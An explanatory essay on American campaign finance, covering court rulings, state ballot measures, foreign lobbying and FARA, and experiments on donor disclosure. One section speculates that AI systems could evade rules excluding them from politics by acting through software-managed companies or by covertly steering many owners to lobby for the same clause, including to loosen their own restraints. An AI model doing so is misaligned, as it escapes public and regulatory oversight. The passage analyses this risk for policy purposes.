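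Both results could be right. A 4-point gain means about four more Republicans in a chamber of 100, which gives the party control only where it would otherwise have had 47 to 50 seats. If the number of Republicans were spread evenly from 30 to 69 across chambers, that would be one chamber in ten, or two or three of the 23 states. Even if each new majority cut the corporate tax rate by a full point, the average rate across the 23 states would fall by only 0.1 points, which would be very hard to detect because states also change their taxes for other reasons.

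Before Citizens United in 2010, companies could already influence tax law by lobbying in every state and giving through PACs, so a lobbyist who wanted a tax break for one firm did not need the ruling. The ruling gave companies another way to help candidates win general elections, but a tax break seldom depends on who wins. Most states must also balance their budgets, which makes large tax cuts difficult for either party.

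### Public funding and disclosure

Governments can also give candidates public money to reduce their need for private money. Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, found that full public funding of state legislative campaigns sharply reduced incumbents' advantage in money and votes, but that the winners were more ideologically extreme. In Arizona, candidates qualified by collecting a set number of $5 donations and received more if a privately funded opponent outspent them. The Supreme Court struck down the extra payments in 2011 because they burdened the opponent's right to spend. The basic grants survive, but Arizona's attorney general is investigating whether three candidates used false $5 donations to obtain millions in public money, according to Mondaq's *Compliance Notes*.

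Disclosure doesn't prevent spending, but it may change what the money achieves. In 2014 several groups spent $10.7 million helping two Republicans win seats on the Arizona commission that sets electricity prices. Three years later the commission let the state's largest utility, Arizona Public Service, raise its rates by 4.5 per cent. The utility's parent company did not admit until 2019 that it had provided $9.4 million to two of the groups, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Appeals court upholds Arizona's anti-dark-money law*. Voters might have chosen differently in 2014 if they had known where the money came from. But the commission might have approved the increase whoever paid for the campaign, since regulators often allow rate rises.

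In 2022 Arizona voters passed Proposition 211 by nearly three to one. It requires groups that spend more than $50,000 on a statewide race to trace large donations to their original source and name anyone who gave $5,000 or more.

### The lawsuits behind Citizens United

In 2002, Congress banned corporations and unions from paying for certain political broadcasts near elections. The Supreme Court upheld the ban 5 to 4 the next year. James Bopp, an Indiana lawyer, spent much of the following decade attacking such laws. He worked partly through the James Madison Center for Free Speech, a small non-profit whose early backers included the DeVos family, heirs to the Amway fortune. In 2010 he told The New York Times that he had had a ten-year plan "to take all this down".

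He chose his plaintiffs carefully. In 2007 he won an exception to the broadcast ban for Wisconsin Right to Life, an anti-abortion group that wanted to run advertisements asking voters to contact their senators. His next client was Citizens United, a conservative non-profit that wanted to offer its critical film about Hillary Clinton on cable television during the 2008 primaries. Both were advocacy groups, which made them much easier to defend as speakers than an oil company would have been.

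Citizens United lost in the lower court and replaced Bopp with Theodore Olson, a former solicitor general. The justices could have decided the case on narrow grounds, for example by exempting films that viewers choose to watch. Instead they ordered a second argument on whether the earlier rulings allowed too much regulation, and in January 2010 they overturned those rulings 5 to 4.

SpeechNow.org, whose case led to super PACs two months later, was also designed to be hard to object to. It accepted money only from individuals and gave nothing to candidates, so the government could not argue that it was a channel for corporate money or a way around contribution limits. Its founder, David Keating, ran the Club for Growth, which campaigns for lower taxes. The Center for Competitive Politics, now called the Institute for Free Speech, was one of the two organisations that represented him.

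No public accounts show the full cost of these cases, but it was small compared with the spending they allowed. Citizens United had an annual budget of about $12 million. If its case used a quarter of one year's budget, it cost $3 million, less than a thousandth of the independent expenditures in the 2024 election cycle.

The price was low mainly because the court had changed, and the same lawsuits would have achieved very little in 2003. Sandra Day O'Connor, who helped write the 2003 opinion upholding the broadcast ban, retired in 2006, and her replacement, Samuel Alito, voted to overturn it. Skilled lawyers also lost cases. In 2010 the court left in place the ban on unlimited gifts to national parties, which Bopp had challenged for the Republican National Committee, and rejected Citizens United's challenge to disclosure rules by 8 votes to 1.

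### Party spending and enforcement

The next major case began in November 2022, when the Republican committees for Senate and House campaigns, J.D. Vance, then a Senate candidate, and Representative Steve Chabot sued the Federal Election Commission over the caps on coordinated party spending. This is money that a party spends in consultation with its own candidate. The plaintiffs expected to lose in the lower courts, which were bound by a 2001 Supreme Court ruling that upheld the caps. They lost and then appealed.

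On 30 June 2026, in NRSC v. FEC, the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to strike down the caps on coordinated party spending. The caps had ranged from $65,300 to $130,600 for House candidates and from $130,600 to about $4.1 million for Senate candidates, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Invalidates Limits On Political Party Coordinated Expenditures*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent quid pro quo corruption, meaning an exchange of money for an official act. In 2001 the Court had also worried that donors would gain undue influence over officials, but the new majority rejected this as a reason for limits, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026).

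Defenders of the caps argued that a donor could get round the limit on gifts to candidates by giving to the party, which would then pay the candidate's bills. Kavanaugh replied that other rules deal with this, because gifts earmarked for a candidate count towards the candidate limit and parties must disclose what they receive. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a party could now "serve as the candidate's checking account", according to WVPE's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026).

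The ruling should help ordinary rich donors more than billionaires. An individual can give a national party committee $44,300 a year for general use, about six times what they can give a Senate candidate for a primary and general election combined. No donor can give a party anything like the $158 million that Musk gave one super PAC in September. In *NRSC v. FEC* (2026), the law firm Skadden also expects super PACs to stay popular.

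Party money now also buys more advertising than it used to. Officials at the Federal Communications Commission decided that party committees qualify for the cheap rates that candidates get. An appeals court threw out that decision, but the Supreme Court restored it on 4 September for the rest of the campaign. A party can therefore pay the candidate's rate for advertisements that the candidate helped to plan.

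In NRSC v. FEC, the Justice Department agreed with the plaintiffs and refused to defend the caps, so Democratic party committees and a court-appointed outside lawyer defended them instead. Nobody defended Florida's own caps of $50,000 for legislative candidates and $250,000 for statewide ones when the state Republican Party sued over them after the ruling. State attorneys took no position, and the Florida Elections Commission agreed to a settlement that a federal judge approved weeks before the election, according to WLRN's *Florida's already loose campaign finance laws just got more relaxed* (2026). Parties can sometimes change a state's rules without persuading its legislature, if the officials being sued don't resist.

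Rules also weaken when nobody enforces them. The Federal Election Commission has six seats, of which one party can hold no more than three, and it needs four votes to open an investigation. It often deadlocked even when every seat was filled. President Trump removed a Democratic commissioner in February 2025, other members left, and from May through at least the end of that year the commission had too few members to act on complaints. It kept publishing disclosure reports, so outsiders could still count the money.

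A regulator can also repeal a rule. On 3 September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed repealing a 2010 rule that stops investment advisers from working for a government client for two years after making certain political contributions. The commission's chair, Paul Atkins, said the rule had imposed heavy penalties for trivial contributions.

### Campaigns to restore limits

In 2014, Lawrence Lessig's super PAC, Mayday PAC, raised about $11 million, partly through online crowdfunding, to elect members of Congress who would support public funding of campaigns. Of the eight candidates it backed, only Walter Jones in North Carolina and Ruben Gallego in Arizona won, both in seats that were safe for their parties. It also spent about $2 million trying to defeat Fred Upton, a senior Michigan Republican, who won easily. Voters say in polls that they dislike money in politics, but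 the issue rarely decides which candidate they choose.

Reformers have done much better with ballot measures, where voters can support limits without voting against their party. The courts have then become the obstacle. The table shows where the main recent laws stood in early December 2026.

| Law | How it passed | What it does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arizona, Proposition 211 (2022) | Voters, nearly 3 to 1 | Requires groups to name original donors | Upheld on appeal |
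| Maine, foreign-influence law (2023) | Voters, 86% | Bans election spending by companies partly owned by foreign governments | A judge permanently blocked important parts |
| Maine, super PAC cap (2024) | Voters, 74.9% | Limits gifts for independent spending to $5,000 a year | Blocked; appeal argued in July 2026 |
| Hawaii, Act 11 (2026) | Legislature | Removes corporations' power to spend on elections | Due to start July 2027; two lawsuits pending |
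| Montana, Initiative 194 (2026) | Voters, 65% | Similar to Hawaii's law | Due to start January 2027; lawsuit pending |
| Michigan, Proposal 2 (2026) | Voters, 81% | Widens disclosure; bans gifts from utilities and large state contractors | Disclosure part blocked for 28 days; ban in force |

Lessig wanted Maine's cap to create a test case. He chose Maine partly because its attorney general does not review ballot initiatives before they go to voters, according to the Maine Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Opponents sued within six weeks of the vote, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine (2025) blocked the cap on 15 July 2025. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on 29 July 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*). It appears not to have ruled yet.

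Lessig (2026), in *If not now, when?*, argues that the SpeechNow judges made a logical mistake. The Court in Citizens United assumed that spending cannot be part of a corrupt bargain if the spender and the candidate do not coordinate. But a super PAC's donor is separate from the super PAC and is free to talk to the candidate. The donor could offer to give the super PAC $10 million in exchange for the candidate's vote, and the super PAC could then spend the money without ever speaking to the candidate.

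A gift to an outside group can be the payment in a bribe. The Ohio utility FirstEnergy secretly gave about $60 million to a non-profit controlled by Larry Householder, who used it to become speaker of the state House and then passed a law worth more than $1 billion to the company's nuclear plants. A jury convicted him of racketeering in 2023. The case is an imperfect example of independent spending because Householder controlled the group himself.

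The Institute for Free Speech, which represents the challengers in Maine, objects that the cap treats PACs unfairly, since party committees could still raise unlimited sums for the same purpose. That complaint is reasonable, but Maine could answer it by capping gifts to parties too. The harder problem for Lessig is that at least six federal appeals courts have followed the reasoning in SpeechNow. He is asking the First Circuit to disagree with all of them, and the Supreme Court would probably decide the question in the end.

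The laws in Montana and Hawaii rely on a different theory. States create corporations and decide what powers they have, so supporters argue that a state can decline to give them the power to spend on elections, and that Citizens United protects only speakers who already have that power. Both laws cover non-profits and companies from other states. Individuals may still spend what they like, so Musk could keep spending in Montana under his own name while Tesla and SpaceX could not, according to UA.News' *Montana approves limits on corporate election spending*.

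Opponents of the Montana Plan filed their lawsuit 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the ballot result, according to The Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). They say the law does indirectly what the Constitution forbids a state to do directly. They also argue it is so vague that a think tank could lose its legal status for rating legislators' votes. The American Civil Liberties Union, which usually disagrees with these opponents, says Hawaii's law also violates the First Amendment.

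The challengers will probably win on current precedent. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down Montana's 1912 ban on corporate election spending, and states generally can't make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a legal benefit. Still, no court has ruled on the corporate-powers argument. Akintola's *Lawsuit Challenges Montana's New Ban on Corporate, Union, and Nonprofit Spending* reports that legislatures in at least 15 other states have considered similar bills. If courts accept the argument, legislators could also use it to let AI systems own property without letting them spend it on elections.

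Even if the Montana law survives, it might not reduce spending much. In MTPR's *'Montana Plan' ballot initiative aims to end dark money spending in Montana* (2026), Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets says that people who want to spend on elections will find a way. The law would remove donors' anonymity, which some value, but plenty of billionaires already donate under their own names.

The Institute for Free Speech is involved in nearly all these disputes. It brought the cases against Maine's cap and the Montana law, one of the two against Hawaii's law, and the one that led a judge to block part of Michigan's law on 2 December. Its clients are mostly small conservative think tanks and advocacy groups. Montana's measure faced no organised opposition campaign after it qualified for the ballot (Thomas 2026, *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*). Opponents had little reason to pay for one, since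 a lawsuit costs much less than winning over a state where 65 per cent of voters favour the law.

These laws also depend partly on officials' willingness to defend them. Hawaii's governor is replacing the attorney general who has been defending Act 11. In *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, Fukumoto (2026) urges state senators to ask the governor's nominee where he stands on the law.

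### Has the change fed on itself?

In a self-reinforcing process, donors would pay to loosen a rule, spend more under the looser rule, and use the extra influence to loosen the next one. American rules have loosened since 2007, and donors have spent far more. But the courts decided Citizens United and SpeechNow before super PACs existed, so the money those rulings released cannot have paid for the lawsuits.

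The extra money could have influenced later rulings by helping to elect senators, who confirm justices. In 2016 a Republican Senate refused to consider Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee, which let Trump fill the seat with Neil Gorsuch. Republicans then had 54 seats, six of which they had won by less than 2.5 points in 2010, 2012 or 2014. For Democrats to have lost control because of outside money, it would have had to decide at least four of those six races, and outside groups also spent heavily for Democrats. Even with Garland in place of Gorsuch, the court would probably have decided NRSC v. FEC the same way, by 5 votes to 4.

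In one small way, a looser federal limit can help parties challenge the others. The December 2014 spending bill that carried Citigroup's derivatives provision also raised what a person could give a national party committee from $32,400 to $324,000 a year, by letting parties open extra accounts. One of these is for legal proceedings, and parties can use it to pay for lawsuits against the remaining limits.

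Wisconsin had a much clearer case, where prosecutors were investigating whether Governor Scott Walker's campaign had illegally coordinated with outside groups in the 2012 recall election. In July 2015 the state Supreme Court ended the investigation, ruling that candidates may work with such groups on advertisements that don't explicitly ask for votes. Groups under investigation had spent millions of dollars to help elect justices in the majority, who ignored the prosecutor's request to step aside. The legislature then wrote the ruling into law, doubled the limits on gifts to candidates and removed the limits on individuals' gifts to parties, which can pass the money on to candidates without limit.

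This is very close to the process critics fear, and it lasted about eight years. Democratic donors also learned to use the new rules. In 2023 the state Democratic Party gave nearly $9 million to Janet Protasiewicz, whose victory gave liberals a majority on the court. The rules are still loose, but the people who loosened them lost the court majority that had protected them, and Musk's spending did not win it back in 2025.

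Such loops have probably not run further mainly because rich donors compete with each other. Looser rules help rich people as a class, but they disagree about most other things, and each side can use whatever freedom the other wins. The federal limits on gifts to candidates have also survived every case so far. Kavanaugh relied on them as a reason to strike down the party caps, so the court would need a different argument to remove them. Congress has raised some limits but has never repealed the whole system by an open vote, perhaps because its members know how their constituents would vote.

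## Does wealth work for owners shut out of politics?

Foreign governments and companies have no constitutional right to spend money on American elections, unlike the Americans who paid to overturn spending limits. They can't vote, stand for office or give to a candidate, but they still pay heavily to influence American policy. The political scientists Jon Pevehouse and Felicity Vabulas estimate that more than $1 in every $7 spent on lobbying the United States comes from foreign interests. Lobbyists for foreign governments must disclose much more than lobbyists for American companies, so researchers know more about lobbying by foreign governments than by any other wealthy outsiders.

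### What foreigners may do

Federal law bars foreign nationals, except permanent residents, from giving to candidates or spending money on elections. Benjamin Bluman and Asenath Steiman, who lived and worked lawfully in the United States but were not permanent residents, challenged the ban in Bluman v. FEC (2011). A three-judge court upheld it. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote that a country may exclude foreign citizens from "activities of democratic self-government". The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in January 2012 without hearing argument (FEC 2012).

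The court also read the ban narrowly in *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission*, so foreigners may pay for advertisements that only discuss an issue but not for ones that urge a vote for or against a candidate. The Campaign Legal Center's *Kavanaugh Decision Created Opening for Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* argues that a foreign government can therefore spend millions secretly as long as it avoids certain phrases.

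Foreign owners can also spend on ballot measures in some states. In 2021 the Federal Election Commission decided that the federal ban on foreign campaign money does not cover ballot measures, though some states have their own bans. Ohio's, from 2024, also covers permanent residents, and a federal appeals court let the state enforce it, according to Courthouse News' *Sixth Circuit OKs Ohio ban on foreign campaign contributions* (2025). In Maine, Hydro-Québec, a power company owned by the government of Quebec, spent more than $20 million defending a power line through the state, but 59 per cent of voters chose to block the line in November 2021. The developer then convinced a jury that it had built enough of the line to have a right to finish it. Hydro-Québec's campaign prompted Maine's 2023 foreign-influence law.

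A foreign company's American subsidiary may sponsor a PAC and pay for independent advertising, provided the money comes from its American business and no foreigner takes part in the decision. American Pacific International Capital, a California company with Chinese owners, gave $1.3 million to a super PAC that supported Jeb Bush for president in 2016. The Federal Election Commission found that a foreign owner had taken part in the decision, and it fined the company and the super PAC a total of $940,000.

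American lobbyists with foreign clients may donate their own money to campaigns. They gave more than $7 million between January 2025 and February 2026, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s "Foreign agents pump cash into campaigns ahead of 2026 elections" (2026). Some of the largest recipients sat on committees that handled matters important to the lobbyists' clients. Using foreign agents' reports from 1998 to 2019, *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* found a very strong link between donating to a legislator and requesting a meeting with her, but it does not claim that the donations secured the meetings.

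### Registration and its enforcement

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938 because it was worried about Nazi propaganda. The Act makes people who do political or public relations work for a foreign client register with the Justice Department and report what they do, including the date of each meeting and the official they met. It does not prohibit the work (Barry, 2026). Registrants reported nearly 130,000 political activities for 2022 and 2023, and Saudi Arabia's agents reported the most, according to the Quincy Institute's *New Research* (2024).

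The Foreign Agents Registration Act has large exemptions. Lobbyists for foreign companies can often register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, which does not require them to name the legislators they meet. Think tanks, many of which take money from foreign governments, also have some exemptions, according to the Quincy Institute's panel discussion *A New Era of Foreign Lobbying Transparency* (2024).

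Breaking the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) can lead to five years in prison, but prosecutions have always been rare. They became even less likely in February 2025, when Pam Bondi, on her first day as attorney general, told prosecutors to bring criminal charges only for conduct similar to "more traditional espionage" and to rely on civil enforcement and guidance for everything else, according to Inside Political Law's *Attorney General Issues Memorandum Regarding FARA Criminal Enforcement* (2025). She also disbanded the FBI task force that had supplied many of the criminal investigations, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026).

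By contrast, a presidential memorandum of September 2025 on political violence directed investigators to look for FARA violations among organisations with foreign ties. The specialist site FARA.us called this a revival of enforcement, but *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*, a law firm review by Danilewitz, Chakravarty and colleagues, still describes 2025 as a year in which enforcement mattered less. Bondi has since left office. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, testifying to a House committee as a critic of the administration, said it was "systematically dismantling" the country's defences against foreign influence (Weissman 2026).

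Weak enforcement also makes it harder to study foreign influence. Kim, Hurst and Siegel (2021) compared compliance with the two disclosure laws before and after the prosecution of Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, for failing to register as a foreign agent, and found that the case improved compliance with FARA. If fear of prosecution makes people register, the records since 2025 are probably less complete than the earlier ones, which the studies of foreign lobbying below use.

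### What foreign lobbying obtains

In the first careful test, *Foreign Lobbies and U.S. Trade Policy*, Gawande, Krishna and Robbins (2006) added foreign lobbies to the Grossman–Helpman model of how governments set tariffs. They found that American tariffs and other import barriers were lower in industries where foreign lobbying was heavier, even after controlling for many other explanations of trade protection.

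Foreign exporters have an advantage over domestic industries when they lobby on tariffs, because removing a tariff usually makes consumers better off. An American industry that wants a tariff is asking for a policy that makes consumers worse off, and Goldberg and Maggi's estimates suggest that governments adopt such policies only in return for very large contributions. Exporters' spending may therefore be effective without being evidence that money could buy a harmful policy.

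Human rights reports are a harder case, because no American benefits from a false one. The State Department publishes a report on every country each year, and a government can lose aid after a bad one. *Nudging the Needle* (Pevehouse and Vabulas 2019) compared these reports with Amnesty International's from 1976 to 2012, using a scale on which researchers had scored both. When a government signed more lobbying contracts, the State Department was more likely to rate it better than Amnesty did the following year. A one-standard-deviation increase in contracts raised that probability by almost 25 per cent, and a one-standard-deviation increase in lobbying spending raised it by about 15 per cent.

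The study compared each country with itself over time and controlled for aid, trade and alliances, so the result is not simply due to rich allies lobbying more. But a government trying to improve its relations with Washington will probably hire lobbyists and send its diplomats to the State Department in the same year, so the lobbyists could get credit for the diplomats' work.

Hye Young You's *Dynamic lobbying* (2023) uses ten years of reports by South Korea's lobbyists to study how they lobbied on the country's trade agreement with the United States, which the two governments signed in 2007 and Congress approved in 2011. The lobbyists contacted many kinds of legislators, but when and how intensively they did so varied with a legislator's position in Congress and existing views on trade. South Korea could afford to keep this up for a decade, and lobbying for a new law seems to require that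 kind of patience.

*Foreign Influence in US Politics* (Grotteria, Miller and Naaraayanan, 2023) uses the largest dataset, which covers more than 230,000 meetings between foreign governments' agents and American officials from 2000 to 2018. Countries that had more meetings with legislators received more aid, and their companies received larger subsidies in those legislators' districts. Because countries may seek meetings when aid is already on the way, Grotteria and colleagues also looked at what happened when a legislator died.

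Researchers compared foreign companies whose home government had been meeting a legislator who died in office with other foreign companies in the same area whose government had not. After the death, the connected companies became 5 percentage points less likely to get a subsidy, and the amount they received fell by 70 per cent. This is much better evidence than a correlation alone, because the death has nothing to do with a company's prospects. But few legislators die in office, and many of the companies will have lost the same one.

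An earlier draft applied the method to foreign aid and estimated that a country lost $4.4 million in aid for each meeting it had held with a legislator who died. An ordinary meeting cannot be worth that much, because at that rate the 180,000 meetings with legislators would account for nearly $800 billion, roughly all the foreign aid the United States gave in those years. The figure may be more accurate for the senior legislators who tend to die in office, or it may mostly be noise.

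Grotteria and colleagues found no sign that voters or donors punished legislators for these meetings. This is partly because legislators avoid the meetings that would hurt them. For example, the data contain no meetings with lobbyists for North Korea.

### TikTok and Ethiopia

The Chinese company ByteDance, which owned the video app TikTok, shows that a rich foreign owner can lose a public political fight. Members of Congress feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. ByteDance reported spending about $8.7 million on federal lobbying in 2023 and nearly $2.7 million in the first three months of 2024 under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. TikTok also ran television advertisements in states where senators faced close races.

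Early in March 2024 a House committee took up a bill to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok urged its users to call Congress, and they swamped the phone lines. The committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day, and the full House passed it 352 to 65 less than a week later. In April, congressional leaders attached a revised version to a foreign aid package, which the Senate passed 79 to 18. President Biden signed the package seven weeks after the original bill was introduced.

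ByteDance had enough access to Congress. According to Carter's *Statement for the Record* (2023), the Chinese government and its affiliates lobbied 643 members of Congress between 2003 and 2018, though ByteDance says it is independent of that government. But the bill was about national security, and hardly any legislator could gain by siding with the company. ByteDance then sued, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law.

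The company did better with the next president, Donald Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in 2020 but came out against the ban in March 2024. On his first day back in office he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and he kept extending the delay for a year, although the law allowed only one extension of 90 days. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred control of the American app to a joint venture led by Oracle and two investment firms. ByteDance kept a 19.9 per cent stake, just under the law's limit, and much of the advertising and shopping business.

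One reason for Trump's change of mind about TikTok may be Jeff Yass, an American investor whose firm owned about 15 per cent of ByteDance. As a citizen, Yass could donate to American campaigns, which ByteDance could not, and he gave about $100 million to conservative causes in the 2024 cycle. He met Trump shortly before Trump changed his position, and in 2025 he gave $16 million to Trump's super PAC. Trump said the two had not discussed TikTok. Trump also had a large following on the app and believed it had helped him with young voters, so he might have protected it anyway.

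Ethiopia spent much less and got the outcome it wanted in a less public dispute. In October 2007 the House passed a bill to withhold some security aid unless Ethiopia released political prisoners. The Ethiopian government had hired the law firm DLA Piper, reportedly for about $50,000 a month, and its lobbyists included Dick Armey, a former House majority leader. The Senate never voted on the bill. Grotteria and colleagues cite this as a case of lobbyists persuading lawmakers not to cut aid.

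The lobbyists had an easy job, though. Ethiopia was fighting Islamist militants in Somalia with American support, the Bush administration opposed the bill, and most bills that pass one chamber go no further. Ethiopia needed only Senate inaction on a subject few voters followed, whereas ByteDance had to stop a popular bill that the president wanted to sign.

### A covert campaign

Foreign governments can also ignore the rules. The best-documented American case is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose employees posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 presidential election. According to the 2018 indictment of its staff, the agency was part of a wider project that also targeted Russians and people in other countries and had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million by September 2016. The agency organised rallies from abroad and bought thousands of Facebook advertisements.

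Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users in April and October 2016 and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, and most of the exposure went to strong Republicans. Seeing more of the agency's posts was not measurably linked to changes in opinions or votes.

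This result fits the small effects of ordinary campaign advertising, but it covers only one platform and one part of the Russian effort. Russian military intelligence also stole emails from Democratic officials and had them published, which dominated the news for days at a time. Nobody has a convincing estimate of how many votes this changed. Researchers also cannot study covert campaigns that were never discovered.

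### AI systems as political spenders

An AI system is further outside politics than a foreigner is. Unlike a foreign company, it cannot own money, sign a contract with a lobbyist or sue in an American court. If an AI system that managed a company's accounts paid a super PAC, the law would treat the payment as the company's.

Some states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred state bodies from granting AI personhood in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and stop AI systems from owning property or running companies. None of the three enacted laws mentions lobbying or elections. They keep AI from spending on either only because a non-person cannot own the money, and a later legislature could repeal them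 with an ordinary bill.

Software could get around rules that shut it out of politics by acting through a company. Since 2021 Wyoming has allowed some limited liability companies to be managed by software. Such a company is a legal person whatever the software's legal status, and it could hire lobbyists or pay for independent advertising. The Lobbying Disclosure Act counts only individuals as lobbyists, so software that wrote to every congressional office might not have to be registered.

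The ban on foreign money suggests a better rule, because it depends on who takes part in the decision as well as on whose name is on the account. Legislators could similarly ban election spending that an AI system decides on. Bluman would help them defend that ban in court, since the ruling lets governments exclude those outside the political community. But while investigators could prove that a Chinese owner had approved a gift, it would be much harder to establish whether a finance director who accepted an AI system's recommendation had made the decision herself.

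If AI systems gained property rights, as some writers propose, the evidence on foreign lobbying might overstate the political power they could buy, because a foreign state also has an embassy, an army and trade to offer or withhold, and an AI system might have nothing comparable. South Korea hosts American troops and Saudi Arabia buys American weapons, and no study fully separates what their lobbyists achieved from what those ties would have achieved alone.

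The evidence could also understate the power of AI systems, because they may work for many domestic owners at once. ByteDance is a closer parallel to them than any state is, since it had no army but did have 170 million American users and American investors who could donate. Congress still voted against it overwhelmingly once the issue became national security, and an AI system that lobbied openly to loosen its own restraints would probably meet the same reaction.

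Lobbying through owners would be much harder to notice. FARA requires lobbyists to name the foreign clients they work for. But if copies of one AI system advised 1,000 American companies, and each company then lobbied for the same clause in a bill, the lobbying reports would list only lawful American clients, without mentioning the system.

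## Does visible spending provoke a public backlash?

ByteDance lost in Congress after its fight over TikTok became public. If voters reliably turned against wealthy spenders when the spending was visible, the backlash would partly limit the influence of political money, no matter whose money it was.

A public backlash leads to stricter rules only if five things happen: the spending becomes public, voters notice it, a candidate campaigns against the donor, the candidate gains votes by doing so, and the winners write stricter rules. If each step had a 50 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, about 3 per cent of spending campaigns would end in a new rule. A weaker backlash could stop earlier and only reduce what each dollar achieves.

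### Noticing who paid

Super PACs often name their donors too late to affect the vote. One that raised its money after 14 October 2026 could wait until 3 December, a month after the election, to name them.

Voters also rarely look at donor records. In an experiment by the Institute for Justice (2015), some participants could choose among 15 sources about a ballot measure: 12 newspaper articles, a voter guide and two campaign adverts. They viewed the sources that mentioned donor records far less than the others. Reading those sources taught people almost nothing about where interest groups stood, while the voter guide did help. The result suits the institute, a law firm that opposes compulsory disclosure, but it is plausible. Donor records probably matter mainly when a reporter or a rival candidate brings them to voters' attention.

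### How voters react to a donor's name

Voters often dislike a candidate who attacks an opponent, but the candidate can avoid this reaction if an outside group makes the attack. Washington Monthly's *Are attack ads by independent groups more effective* (2012) describes an experiment by Deborah Jordan Brooks and Michael Murov, who showed people the same attack advert with different sponsors. The advert worked better when it came from an invented group than from the opposing candidate. The group's version was no more persuasive, but the candidate's version provoked a backlash against the candidate. Dowling and Wichowsky (2015) found the same pattern in three experiments. The likeliest reason, according to a summary by the Scholars Strategy Network, is that many voters do not connect candidates with adverts that groups run for them.

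Naming the donors removes some of this advantage. For *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed 1,213 people a real super PAC advert from the 2010 Missouri Senate race. Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013) reports that a plain list of the group's top five donors made the advert less effective, but a news article naming the top donors did not. An article saying the group kept its donors secret reduced the advert's effectiveness the most. Dowling and Wichowsky suggest that voters pay more attention to a simple list, as they do to nutritional labels.

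Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, found that disclosing donors made a group's attack ad about as effective as a candidate's. Groups with small donors had no advantage over groups with large ones, which counts against the idea that voters punish big money in particular.

The size of the effect is clearest in a later experiment. In *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) showed 2,020 online participants a professionally made advert attacking an invented state senator, and varied only the notice at the end. Every version cut his rating by more than one point on a five-point scale. Naming four donors, who had given between $1.1 million and $3 million each, reduced the damage slightly compared with no notice, but the difference could have been due to chance. A notice saying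 that the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors" did not reduce the damage. This seems to contradict the 2013 result, but a notice at the end of an advert is much easier to miss than a whole news article.

These experiments provide evidence only for the weaker kind of backlash. Disclosing the donor makes an attack less effective, but the attack still hurts its target, so the donor is better off paying for it than staying out.

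The evidence is stronger for candidates in primaries. *Voters Use Campaign Finance Transparency and Compliance Information* (Wood, 2022) described two invented state senate candidates to 504 people. Some also read that transparency advocates had given one candidate a C, because groups with anonymous donors supported her, and the other an A for disclosing more than the law required. Compared with participants who did not read this, they rated themselves about 9 points less likely to vote for the first candidate on a 100-point scale, and about 4 points more likely to vote for the second. The letter grades may explain part of the effect.

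In a second experiment, 1,490 people chose between pairs of candidates whose traits varied at random. They were 6 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate who had discouraged support from anonymous donors than one who had accepted it. The effect was about as large when the candidate disagreed with them on policy. Missing a filing deadline had twice as large an effect, making people 12 points less likely to choose a candidate.

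A loss of 6 points would decide many primaries. But participants read about the money just before choosing, and the experiment did not count the votes the money might have won. Wood notes that in general elections, party labels influence voters more than campaign finance does.

### What the public thinks of political money

Most people already think that donations buy political influence. Weschle (2023) cites a 2015 New York Times survey in which 85 per cent said that legislators at least sometimes promote policies that directly help their donors. In a 2023 Pew survey, about 80 per cent said that large donors have too much influence over Congress. People are less hostile to wealth itself. In a 2021 Pew survey, more than half said it was neither good nor bad for the country that some people have a billion dollars.

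The belief that both parties serve donors is common, but it may not hurt any particular candidate much, because voters who hold it have no reason to switch parties. It has more effect when people vote on a ballot measure about money in politics, as in Montana and Michigan in 2026.

### AI and data centres in 2026

The 2026 midterms look like a backlash against technology money. An NBC exit poll reported by NDTV Profit found that two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though other issues mattered more, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities opposed having one built in their community, and most of those opponents voted Democratic. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a Hart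 Research poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters. Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in that result, publicised the poll.

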